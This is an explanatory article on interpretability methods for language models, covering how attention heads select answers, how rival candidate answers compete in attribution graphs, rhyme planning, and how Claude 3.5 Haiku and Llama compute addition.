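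Several feature matches can contribute at once. Haiku completes "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary" with "Sue". In this example, a "Mary" feature matched a "token after Mary" feature, and "name of aunt or uncle" features separately matched each other. Pairs that combined a feature from one match with a feature from the other contributed little.

For the war question, the heads that brought "B" forward did use "correct answer" features as keys. They always tended somewhat to attend to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. An intervention tested this by weakening the features on option B and adding them to another option. It acted on the key side, which the original experiments had not isolated. The origin of the "correct answer" features is less clear. They seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features from the question,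 but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

In another case, Haiku completes 'Le contraire de "petit" est' with "grand", French for "large". The earlier graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features but did not explain the reversal. Kamath and colleagues found that a few heads carried those edges, and that inhibiting "opposite" features on the query side made the model predict synonyms of "small" instead.

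In one pair of prompts, the answer seems to depend almost entirely on which attention head is used. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that it first works out the colour and then compares, although they had expected this. In both cases, features on "banana" fed the later features that led to the answer, and the small differences between those inputs didn't explain why the answers differed.

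One set of attention heads, which the researchers call concordance heads, attended from "yellow" to "banana" and activated a feature for plausible properties. Another set, discordance heads, attended from "red" to "banana" and activated a feature for discordant statements. Adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

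### Many pairs and many heads

The number of products grows with the square of the number of active features. With 100 active features at each of two positions, one head's score for that pair has 10,000 products. A 1,000-token prompt has about 500,000 pairs of positions, which makes about 5 billion products per head. With head loadings, the researcher only has to examine the heads and positions behind an important edge.

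There may also be only a few products that matter. In an example from *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a single pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other. The paper also separates a head's average query from the part specific to the current token, which makes it possible to identify tokens that the head favours whatever the query, as in the "constant" row of the table above.

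Another way to reduce the work is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that each head attends to fewer tokens. Across ten graphs, the retrained model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the ordinary model to account for 90% of the attribution. But such a graph explains the retrained model, which may not produce its answers the same way as the original.

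Behaviour spread over several heads is harder to change. To stop Haiku from repeating "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of its heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, later heads start attending to it, much like the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't intervening on, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads.

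Ameisen and colleagues worried about a harder case, attention superposition, in which a behaviour makes sense only when one looks at several heads together. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) say they suspect this happens but have no confirmed example in a real language model.

A single head can also have several unrelated behaviours. For example, an early head in Haiku links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the pieces of long words, and successive line breaks. A label such as "answer-selection head" therefore describes a head's role on the prompts studied, not necessarily everything it does.

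### Stated harm and the wrong letter

In November 2025, Anthropic used these methods to explain why Haiku sometimes chooses a wrong letter. The researchers wrote 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and paired each question with a statement that the user intended to do something harmful with the answer. Haiku answered every question correctly without the statement, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the statement was included.

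The researchers considered three explanations. The statement might change which answer the model represents as correct. The heads might still select the correct option, but a later component might reverse the choice. Or something might interfere with the heads themselves.

The first explanation fits few of the questions. The "correct answer" feature became weaker overall, but in 93% of cases it was still stronger on the correct option than on the wrong one. The second explanation also failed, because the heads that normally select the answer had often attended to the wrong option before any later component could reverse the choice.

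The interference came mainly from a query-side feature for refusing a harmful request and offering an alternative. This feature interacted with "harm detection" features on the key side, which lowered the attention score. At one typical head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The query-side feature's interaction with the "correct answer" feature was negligible.

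In the invented table, a harm term of −3 on the 1945 option would reduce its score to 0.5, the same as the others, even with the "correct answer" feature at full strength. A similar effect would explain why accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing between two options would give. A mechanism that reliably picked the wrong answer would score near 0%. The researchers did find that the two options received similar attention, with the wrong one often slightly ahead.

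Steering against the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Steering only on the query side of some middle-layer heads worked equally well, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. The evidence about the "harm detection" feature is more mixed. Strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but weakening it on the correct option didn't reliably help. The model may represent harm with many features, so weakening one isn't enough. Error terms also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers hadn't worked out.

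A letter can therefore lose without any component acting directly on its logit. The selection heads still copy a letter to the output, but from the wrong option. Direct logit attribution would probably show them promoting "A" and might find no component that suppresses "B", because the suppression happens in the attention scores.

Anthropic presents the study as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting. It covers one model and one kind of question. The base model, before assistant training, scored 100% even with the harmful statements, but the researchers don't know whether later training created the mechanism or extended an existing one.

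### Do all models mark the correct answer?

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* argues that the mechanism can't work when the options come before the question. A transformer processes each option using only earlier text, so it can't mark an option's tokens as correct if the question hasn't appeared yet. Some Llama 3 models still do well in this format. On easy science questions, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 98.6% with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. In three combinations of model and task, nearly the same heads contributed most to the correct letter in both formats.

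This is a good reason not to treat "correct answer" features as the general explanation. It doesn't rule them out when the question comes first, because the same heads could respond to different features in the two formats. According to the post, its list of heads can't distinguish these cases.

Luger and colleagues found some flexibility of this kind in Haiku. One of its answer-selection heads was also active in sentiment classification and dialogue, with different features each time. The head always copied what was stored at the token it attended to. Its query-key part matched features for being about to produce certain content with content of that kind that other components had marked as relevant. They think this may be one general behaviour, but they examined only a handful of examples. Nobody has shown that Llama's heads work this way.

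A model can also choose an option before it reaches the answer position. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Right after the last option, a classifier could predict which option the model would choose. When the letters were shuffled, a classifier trained to predict the letter failed at that point but worked close to the answer. These models seem to pick an option first and attach its letter later. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, traced the prediction of the letter to attention in a few middle layers. Examining only the heads at the last position may therefore show how the model retrieved the letter but miss where it chose the option.

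### Putting attention into the graph

Decomposing query-key products requires a set of features, and those from an ordinary SAE may describe much that has no effect on attention. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* instead trains separate transcoders for queries and keys. Because they learn to reproduce the attention pattern, they avoid using features on the many parts of queries and keys that barely affect it. A second training step searches for a small set of feature pairs that is enough to explain the pattern. The resulting features can help explain why a head attended to a position, but they still have to be connected to what the head copied.

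*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa, which replaces the whole attention layer with thousands of small learned attention heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each head writes along a single direction, like a transcoder feature. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines these heads with transcoders in graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. Each attention unit has its own node, and selecting it lists the query and key features that contributed most to where the unit attended.

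This is probably the easiest way to examine an attention-driven choice in an open model. However, Luger and colleagues point out that a head that copies any token has to write along many directions, so a method of this type splits one copying behaviour into many units. The query-key part of each unit can also still be complex.

Other methods need no replacement layers. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds matching query and key features without training. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits the query and key matrices into parts and studies how pairs of parts interact. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traces the signals behind each head's attention from a single run of the model.

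### Signs that a graph has missed the choice

Many graphs still leave all this out. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, for example, freezes attention in the standard way. The completeness and replacement scores don't reveal the problem, because they penalise error nodes and treat an edge through frozen attention as fully explained. The Aunt Sally graph could score well on both. A researcher has to look for other signs:

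- The main path runs from a word in the prompt to the same word in the output, with no step that explains why the model chose that word.
- The same explanation would fit a rejected answer, as with "(c)" in the war question.
- A word that should matter has almost no influence, like "National" in the acronym graph.
- Two prompts with opposite answers have similar features feeding into the important steps, as in the banana example.
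- Changing a feature changes the answer in the original model, although the graph gives that feature little or no role.

To test whether an intervention acts through attention, a researcher can run it twice, once with the attention weights frozen and once with them free to change. If the answer changes only in the second run, the intervention works by changing where heads attend. The next step is then to find those heads and split their attention scores into products.

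## Rival answers within one prompt

In the multiple-choice question about World War II, the prompt contained the candidate answers, and attention heads selected one. Often a model has to supply the candidates itself. For example, on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues studied gave "basketball" a probability of 65.3%, "golf" 6.6%, "football" 2.1% and several other sports about 1% each.

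Three arrangements can produce such a ranking, and a prompt may involve all of them. A shared part promotes a whole class of answers, such as sports. A specific part promotes one member of the class. A suppressive link runs from one candidate's features to another candidate, and either lowers its logit directly or weakens the features that promote it. For two candidates A and B,

$$y_A = S + P_A - K_{B \to A}, \qquad y_B = S + P_B - K_{A \to B},$$

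where $S$ is what the shared part adds to both logits, $P_A$ is what A's own features add to A, and $K_{A \to B}$ is what A's features take away from B. In the logit difference, $S$ cancels out.

Suppose $S$ is 4, $P_A$ is 3, $P_B$ is 1, and A's features lower B's logit by 1, while B's features don't affect A's logit. The logits are then 7 for A and 4 for B. Removing the shared part lowers them to 3 and 0, so A still ranks above B, but a token from outside the class may now rank above both. Removing A's features instead leaves A at 4 and raises B to 5, which puts B above A.

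B's logit rises from 4 to 5 in that case only because of the suppressive link, but its *probability* would rise even without the link, since softmax redistributes the probability A loses. A runner-up becoming the top answer when the winner is removed is therefore not evidence of suppression. The researcher has to check whether the runner-up's logit or the activity of its features increased.

### Two paths to "basketball"

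The graph for the Michael Jordan prompt has two main paths. One starts at the words "plays" and "sport" and leads through sport features to "say a sport" features, which promote basketball, football and other sports. The other starts at the name and leads to features for discussing basketball, which generally promote "basketball" and suppress "football". The name features and some of the sport features also have direct edges to the "basketball" logit, carried by attention alone.

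One of the basketball features has negative edges to every sport among the likely outputs, including basketball. Its edge to "football" is the most negative (−0.045) and its edge to "basketball" the least (−0.012). It seems to help "basketball" by lowering the logits of the other sports more. A researcher who looked only at the "basketball" logit would classify the feature as working against that answer.

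The interventions described earlier support this account. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the name group or the sport group, the "basketball" logit fell sharply, but the other group changed much less. If the name group raised the logit by activating the sport group, inhibiting the name group should have weakened the sport group substantially. Inhibiting the basketball features, which lie partway along the path from the name, also had a large effect on the logit.

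These results concern how strongly the model promotes "basketball", a slightly different question from why it prefers "basketball" to "football". If both answers share the sport path, inhibiting it should lower both logits by similar amounts. Inhibiting the basketball features should mainly reduce the gap between the logits. Recording both logits when repeating the experiment would test these predictions.

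In the acronym prompt, inhibiting the features for "Group", which supply the G, cut the probability of "DAG" from 99% to 1%. The model's new top answer was "ADA", at 85%, followed by "DAM" and "DAN". All three contain D and A, which the remaining paths still promoted.

### "Rabbit" and "habit"

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Important parts of the circuit for "rabbit" were active at the line break before the second line, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only at the end of the second line. At the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit".

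The researchers then changed features at the line break and measured what the model would write after "starving". They inhibited features by multiplying their activations by −10.

| Change at the line break | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | "rabbit" 81%, "habit" 19% |
| Inhibit "rabbit" | "habit" 95%, "rabbit" 2% |
| Inhibit "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, "rat" 6% |
| Inhibit the "it" rhyme | "jaguar" 35%, "cobra" 21% |
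| Inhibit the "it" rhyme, add an "ee" rhyme | "chimpanzee" 42%, "flea" 10% |

The circuits for both candidates share the rhyme features. Inhibiting these reduced the activity of both candidates' features to less than a tenth of normal. The model still named animals, so something other than the rhyme, perhaps the meaning of the line so far, must also promote animals.

Inhibiting "rabbit" left the "habit" features at 98% of their normal activity. "Habit" apparently became the output because its main competitor was gone, not because "rabbit" had been suppressing it. However, constrained patching could have hidden some suppression within the patched layers.

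The candidates also affect the words before the rhyme. In the graph for "like", the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which lead up to phrases such as "like a". When the researchers inhibited "rabbit" and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit".

When one answer is inhibited, the rival that benefits depends on how much of the line is already written. "Habit" was the obvious replacement for "rabbit" only when the model had already written most of the line. When Lindsey and colleagues sampled the whole second line 500 times, 34% of the lines ended in "habit", 34% in "it" and 22% in "rabbit". Inhibiting "rabbit" raised "it" to 44% and lowered "habit" to 26%.

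Steering towards a new word worked only at the line break, where the planning features were active. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" there, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Haiku therefore usually writes towards a word injected at the line break, but this experiment doesn't show how often it plans one without intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have lacked features for the other planned words, or the model may not always plan.

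### When a candidate counts as a plan

A word can be detectable inside a model long before the model outputs it, without affecting anything in between. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen therefore require a planned word to meet two conditions. Its representation must cause the model to output the word at a position beyond the next token (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to the word (backward planning).

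For example, a model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from outputting "Austin" after "is". This would be forward planning, and it would be backward planning only if the representation also helped produce "is", which is unlikely because the model can predict "is" without representing the capital.

Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" rather than its rival "a", because the word after it should be "accountant". Features that detect the need for an article probably promote both "a" and "an", while the "accountant" features favour "an".

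All five models got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but only the largest did so for "an", and the two smallest always answered "a". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made the answers worse mainly in "an" cases. Multiplying those features by five in cases the models had got wrong greatly improved the answers, again mainly for "an". The models seem to default to "a", the more common article, so the planned word matters mostly when it requires "an".

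The "accountant" features might raise "an" simply because they write in a direction that happens to promote it. To check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions with all other features frozen. The effects became much weaker, which suggests that the planned word influences the article largely through separate features that choose it.

The models planned less on couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time. In its circuit, features for the approaching end of the second line cause attention to copy features for the rhyming sound from the end of the first line. Replacing those sound features with ones from another couplet made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they met the forward condition.

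To test the backward condition, the researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the one written under steering. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme and had it complete each line. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the earlier words of the steered line did not make that rhyme any more likely. The larger models sometimes had features for a specific word shortly before a set phrase, such as "night" before "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets.

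These Qwen models seem to carry a whole class of rhymes forward and select a word late, whereas Haiku often has particular words active at the line break. The position of the plan may differ too. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) cites steering experiments on open models with up to 30 billion parameters. In most of those models, the plan was at the last word of the line rather than at the line break. The paper also distinguishes plans that a probe can detect from sites where patching changes the output.

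### A wrong answer that is also a needed step

A feature can promote a rival answer and still be necessary for the right one. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku writes "27". In the graph from Lindsey and colleagues, a feature for adding 4 and 5 promotes the token "9", which would be wrong here, but it also supplies the 9 that a second feature multiplies by 3 to get 27.

Another group of features responds to expressions in which a sum will be multiplied. These help activate the addition and multiplication features, along with a feature that seems to mark the 9 as an intermediate result. "9" is among the tokens this last feature suppresses most, so it could prevent the model from answering too early.

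But that suppression is weak in the graph, and the strongest negative inputs to the "9" logit come from error nodes. The graph therefore explains how the model promotes "27" much better than how it rules out "9". Ablating the addition feature would not test the suppression, because it should lower both logits. A better test would inhibit only the feature for the intermediate 9 and check whether the model began to answer "9".

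### A runner-up diagnosis

Lindsey and colleagues also described a patient to Haiku and asked it for one other symptom to check. The patient was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea and mildly raised liver enzymes. Haiku's two most likely answers were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a serious complication of pregnancy, and in the graph, features for that diagnosis led to both answers. Features for disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts were also active.

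The researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features. Among five groups of features for related symptoms, activity fell to zero in four and to 37% of normal in the fifth. The model then suggested asking about decreased appetite and explained that the patient might have gallbladder disease.

The second most likely token, "proteinuria", did not take over because it depended on the same diagnosis as the winner and lost its support at the same time. The alternative answer came from the competing diagnosis, one step further back. The features for that diagnosis stayed at 98% of their normal activity, so there is again no sign that the leading candidate had been suppressing them.

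Judging by the model's explanation, the gallbladder features probably produced the new answer, but this experiment did not test them directly. Inhibiting the features for both diagnoses together would show whether "decreased appetite" depends on the gallbladder features.

### Drawing a graph for the runner-up

A standard graph can include several likely outputs, but it mostly shows the circuit for the top one. Because influence is weighted by probability, "football" at 2.1% counts about a thirtieth as much as "basketball" at 65.3%, and pruning may remove features that matter only to "football". A researcher can see the circuit for "football" by tracing back from its logit alone, which takes one more backward pass and a new round of pruning. They can then compare the signs of each feature's paths to the two logits.

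Features that raise the logits of both answers are shared by their circuits. Others are specific to one answer, either raising its logit or suppressing its rival's. A graph of the logit difference cannot distinguish these two effects, because raising "basketball" and lowering "football" change the difference in the same way.

The position matters as much as the token. After "His hunger was like a starving", a graph for "habit" would explain an ending that the line was not written for. The two versions of the line first differ after "was", where the model writes either "like" or "a". Comparing the graphs for those two words would better explain why the line ended as it did.

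Sometimes the rivals are whole responses, such as answering a question and refusing to answer it. Haiku usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues used the token "I" as a stand-in for refusing. When no token marks a behaviour, Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing back from a direction in activation space that represents it. A researcher could find this direction by taking the model's average activations when it shows the behaviour and subtracting its average activations when it does something else.

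### Rivals that the graph leaves out

All of these methods start from active features, so they can miss the "can't answer" features that familiar names switch off in Haiku.

Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 from features that detect a user's question and −4 from features for familiar people. Its total input is −1, below the threshold, so its activation is zero. Without the negative input, its activation would have been 3, and the model might have declined to answer. A researcher who suspects this can add the feature to the graph and trace its inputs in the usual way, but it is hard to know which of tens of millions of inactive features to add.

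Comparing Michael Jordan with the unknown Michael Batkin narrows the search. When asked to name Batkin's sport in one word, Haiku had a 99.7% probability of starting its answer with "I", the beginning of an apology. Lindsey and colleagues found that "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks something, and that features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For Jordan, features for his name and for known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, which were 10% as active as they were for Batkin.

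Interventions supported most of this account:

- Boosting the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt cut the probability of "I" to 9%. The new top answer was "chess", at 51%.
- Inhibiting the "can't answer" features on the same prompt also made "chess" the top answer.
- Boosting the "can't answer" features on the Jordan prompt gave "I" 54% and "basketball" 34%.
- Boosting the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal at any strength that left the model working.

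The last result and the high strengths needed elsewhere suggest that part of the circuit is missing. Still, the answer "Chess" reflects the part that was found. With the refusal removed, the features that promote sports in general made the model name one, but it had no information about Batkin that could favour a particular sport.

The same circuit can fail on a real name. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited the "known answer" features strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. A graph limited to active features might explain why Haiku chose that title, but not why it named a paper instead of declining.

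Refusing can suppress another response. Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. In the graph, the refusal features and the features for the assistant's role both inhibit features for warning the user. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the features that recognise the conversation format, the refusal features weakened too, and Haiku opened with a warning not to mix the two chemicals. Unlike with "rabbit" and "habit", one candidate does seem to suppress another here. But the intervention weakened both sources of inhibition, so it does not show how much of the suppression came from the refusal.

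Comparing the Jordan and Batkin prompts could not have revealed those warning features, because neither prompt calls for a warning. A pair of prompts exposes only the features that become active on one of them, so the researcher still has to guess what the model might have done instead.

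## From single prompts to general rules: the case of addition

The graphs for Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin each explain the model's answer to one prompt. To claim that a model follows the same steps on many prompts, a researcher needs connections that don't depend on the prompt. Transcoder features have such connections because they read and write with the same vectors on every prompt.

### Weights that don't depend on the prompt

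One feature can affect a later one in three ways. It can write to the residual stream at a position where the later feature reads it directly, attention heads can first carry its output to another position, or it can act through other features in between. Only the direct route has a strength that is fixed in advance, which Ameisen and colleagues call the virtual weight. For an earlier feature $s$ and a later feature $t$,

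$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell},\; e_t \Big\rangle,$$

where $d_s^{\ell}$ and $e_t$ are the decoder and encoder vectors from the edge formula. Suppose $s$ writes to three layers before $t$ reads, and the three vectors have dot products of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 with $e_t$. The virtual weight is then 0.6. Whenever $s$ has an activation of 4, this route adds 2.4 to the input of $t$, apart from the rescaling by normalisation.

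The virtual weight leaves out any effect that passes through attention or other features. In the acronym graph, for example, attention carried the output of the "Digital" features to the last position, so their virtual weights would miss that step. A researcher could calculate a separate weight for each attention head, but its effect would still depend on the attention shares, which differ between prompts. Virtual weights are therefore best suited to computations at a single position.

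The sum over layers may also include connections that the original model doesn't have. In two open cross-layer transcoders, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any real neuron. This result is preliminary, but it is a reason to test important virtual weights by intervention.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues used virtual weights to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes prompts such as "calc: 36+59=". They plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums on a square grid, with one number on each axis. These are the same recordings that exposed the labelling mistakes described earlier. A feature that depends on the sum appears as diagonal lines, because pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. One that depends on the last digits appears as regularly spaced points.

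In the graph for 36+59, the computation splits into routes that run side by side:

- **Rough size.** Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for adding two numbers of about those sizes. This activates a feature for sums near 92.
- **Last digit.** Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature that the researchers label "_6 + _9", where the underscore stands for any digits. This activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

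Another route, of medium precision, helps estimate the size. The routes feed into features for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer.

The rough estimate only has to narrow the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, because exactly one of them ends in the right digit, 5. The model also doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens. When Anthropic's researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, including the carried 1. But the graph for the answer 95 contained the same kinds of features as the graph for the plain sum.

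### Separating the last digit from the size

To test this account, Ameisen and colleagues inhibited one group of features at a time by multiplying their activations by −1. Inhibiting the last-digit features of either number suppressed the whole last-digit route but left the rough-size route mostly intact. Inhibiting the rough-size features did the reverse.

When they inhibited the feature for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 with high confidence. When they inhibited the feature for the 9, it answered 91. Both answers stayed in the nineties, which supports the claim that the last digit and the size are separate, but the results don't explain where the new last digit came from. If the model had used the remaining digit twice, the first answer would end in 8, as it did, because 9 + 9 = 18, but the second would end in 2, because 6 + 6 = 12. Inhibiting a feature by a factor of −1 does more than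 remove it, so the new digit may partly be a product of the intervention.

Inhibiting the "_6 + _9" feature itself spread the model's answers over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if the model still represented the sum's approximate size but not its last digit.

### Why the model needs a lookup step

It might seem simpler for one feature to detect every pair of numbers with a given sum. Ameisen and colleagues show that a transcoder feature can't do this in one step. If it receives information about each number separately, its input before the threshold has the form

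$$h(a,b) = f(a) + g(b) + c,$$

where $f$ and $g$ can be any functions and $c$ is a constant. It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4),$$

because both sides contain the same four terms plus $2c$. Suppose the feature is active on 1+4 and on 2+3. Both terms on the left are then above the threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. A feature for "the sum is 5" would therefore also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, which have different sums. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

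A feature for one pair of last digits doesn't have this problem. If it is active on 36+59 and 16+29, the constraint requires it to be active on at least one of 36+29 and 16+59. Both of these also add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, so the feature should be active on them anyway.

Such features act like entries in an addition table, so Ameisen and colleagues call them lookup table features. A later feature can combine several entries that give the same result. In Haiku, the feature that promotes numbers ending in 5 receives input from the features for 6+9, 7+8 and other pairs. A full table of last digits has only 100 entries, so the model can handle all 10,000 sums by combining a modest number of entries with estimates of each sum's size.

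The researchers found this structure by calculating virtual weights only between features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most connections made sense given the plots of the two features they linked. Features for single numbers feed into lookup features, which feed into features for sums. Features at each stage also affect the output directly. For example, the "_6 + _9" feature promotes numbers ending in 5. Almost no features represent the complete answer before the very last layers. The 18-layer model has similar but less precise features, and it got 98.6% of the sums right, compared with 100% for Haiku.

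### The same feature in journals and tables

The "_6 + _9" feature is also active in texts that contain no plus sign. One is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the publication year, 1995. The volume number goes up by one each year, and the year before the first volume was 1959, so the model can get the answer by adding 36 to 59. The graph for this prediction combines features from the plain sums with features for journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in years ending in 0.

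When Anthropic's researchers replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with the "_9 + _9" feature, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence for the lookup table than the answers of 98 and 91, because the researchers inserted a particular entry and the model gave the matching last digit.

The same feature was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict the minute at which an observation ended. The observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted minute 45. In both cases, some earlier computation must determine that addition is needed and which numbers to add. The researchers have not explained how the model does this.

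### Addition in other models

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B also reuses its addition mechanism. Asked which month is six months after August, the model first calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the part of the activation that represents the sum from the prompt "6+8=" into questions about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made the model output the expected number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases.

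They traced much of this calculation to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. As the sum increases, the activity of each of the 28 neurons repeats at a regular interval, such as every 2, 5, 10 or 100. A neuron that repeats every 10 tracks the sum's last digit, while one that repeats every 100 better indicates its overall size. This resembles the separate routes in Haiku, although the neurons produce the result jointly and don't each look up one pair of digits.

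The parallelogram constraint doesn't apply to these neurons, because Llama's gated MLPs multiply two inputs. On the questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons receive one number through the gate side and the other through the up side. In gated models, the lookup step in a transcoder graph may therefore partly reflect how transcoders work rather than how the model adds.

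However, transcoders find the same mechanism in Llama. In three open transcoders, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* identified features that closely match these neurons. Ablating those features' contributions reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features had a strong effect.

The mechanism may not extend to all arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) compared the 100 most important neurons per layer for addition and subtraction, separately for each digit position. On average, the two operations shared about 19% of these neurons for the units, 9% for the tens and 20% for the hundreds. It also found that the circuits for different digits work largely independently, and that carrying is probably handled elsewhere.

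### Large weights that do nothing

Virtual weights are much harder to interpret when the analysis isn't limited to a narrow task. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Some made sense, such as a connection with a feature for ultimate frisbee, but many had no clear relation to games.

Many virtual weights between features are thought to come from interference, a side effect of superposition. With three features in two dimensions, for example, the most even arrangement puts their unit vectors 120° apart. Every pair then has a dot product of −0.5, even if the features are unrelated. In a large model, two features can have a large virtual weight between them without ever being active together, in which case the weight never affects the output.

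Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, reproduced this in very small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. They trained two copies from different random starting points. The weights that the task required were large in both copies, but the interference weights differed. In a more complex version of the network, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them.

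Ameisen and colleagues looked for signs of the same problem in the 18-layer model, using about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. This isn't conclusive, because the connections might matter on rare text outside the sample.

### Correcting for co-activation

One way to remove interference is to give more weight to connections between features that are often active together. Ameisen and colleagues define the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA, as

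$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\; V_{st},$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the two features and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large body of text. The fraction is the average activation of the source, counting each token in proportion to how active the target is there. The table shows how this would change four invented connections into the game-name feature.

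| Source feature | Virtual weight | Average source activation, weighted by target | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate frisbee | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Unrelated, never active with the target | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Always switches the target off | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Active on almost all text | 0.02 | 40 | 0.8 |

The correction rightly removes the unrelated feature, but it also removes the feature that switches the target off, which co-activation statistics miss, as noted earlier. It can also give a tiny virtual weight a high score just because its source is so often active, as the last row shows. Ameisen and colleagues found many such cases, so TWERA does more than filter out interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) adds that the scores depend on the text used to calculate them, which makes them less reliable as a description of the model's weights alone.

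Even so, more of the top connections made sense for the game-name feature after the correction. A learned ranking may do better. On a toy network with known interference, Arora, Acharya and colleagues found that Matryoshka Attribution separated useful weights from interference more cleanly than the other methods they tried. Removing the lowest-ranked weights even improved the network's accuracy.

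### Which weights help a real model?

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, Anthropic, August 2026) measures interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Rewriting the model as direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs produced about 331 million virtual weights.

They scored these weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. Its helpfulness is how much the model's loss rises when they remove it, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. For a weight $w$ that connects a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$,

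$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big],$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is 0.25 when the token has a probability of 0.5, but only about 0.0001 when its probability is 0.0001. A weight that promotes such an implausible token would have to be 50 times as large to be equally effective.

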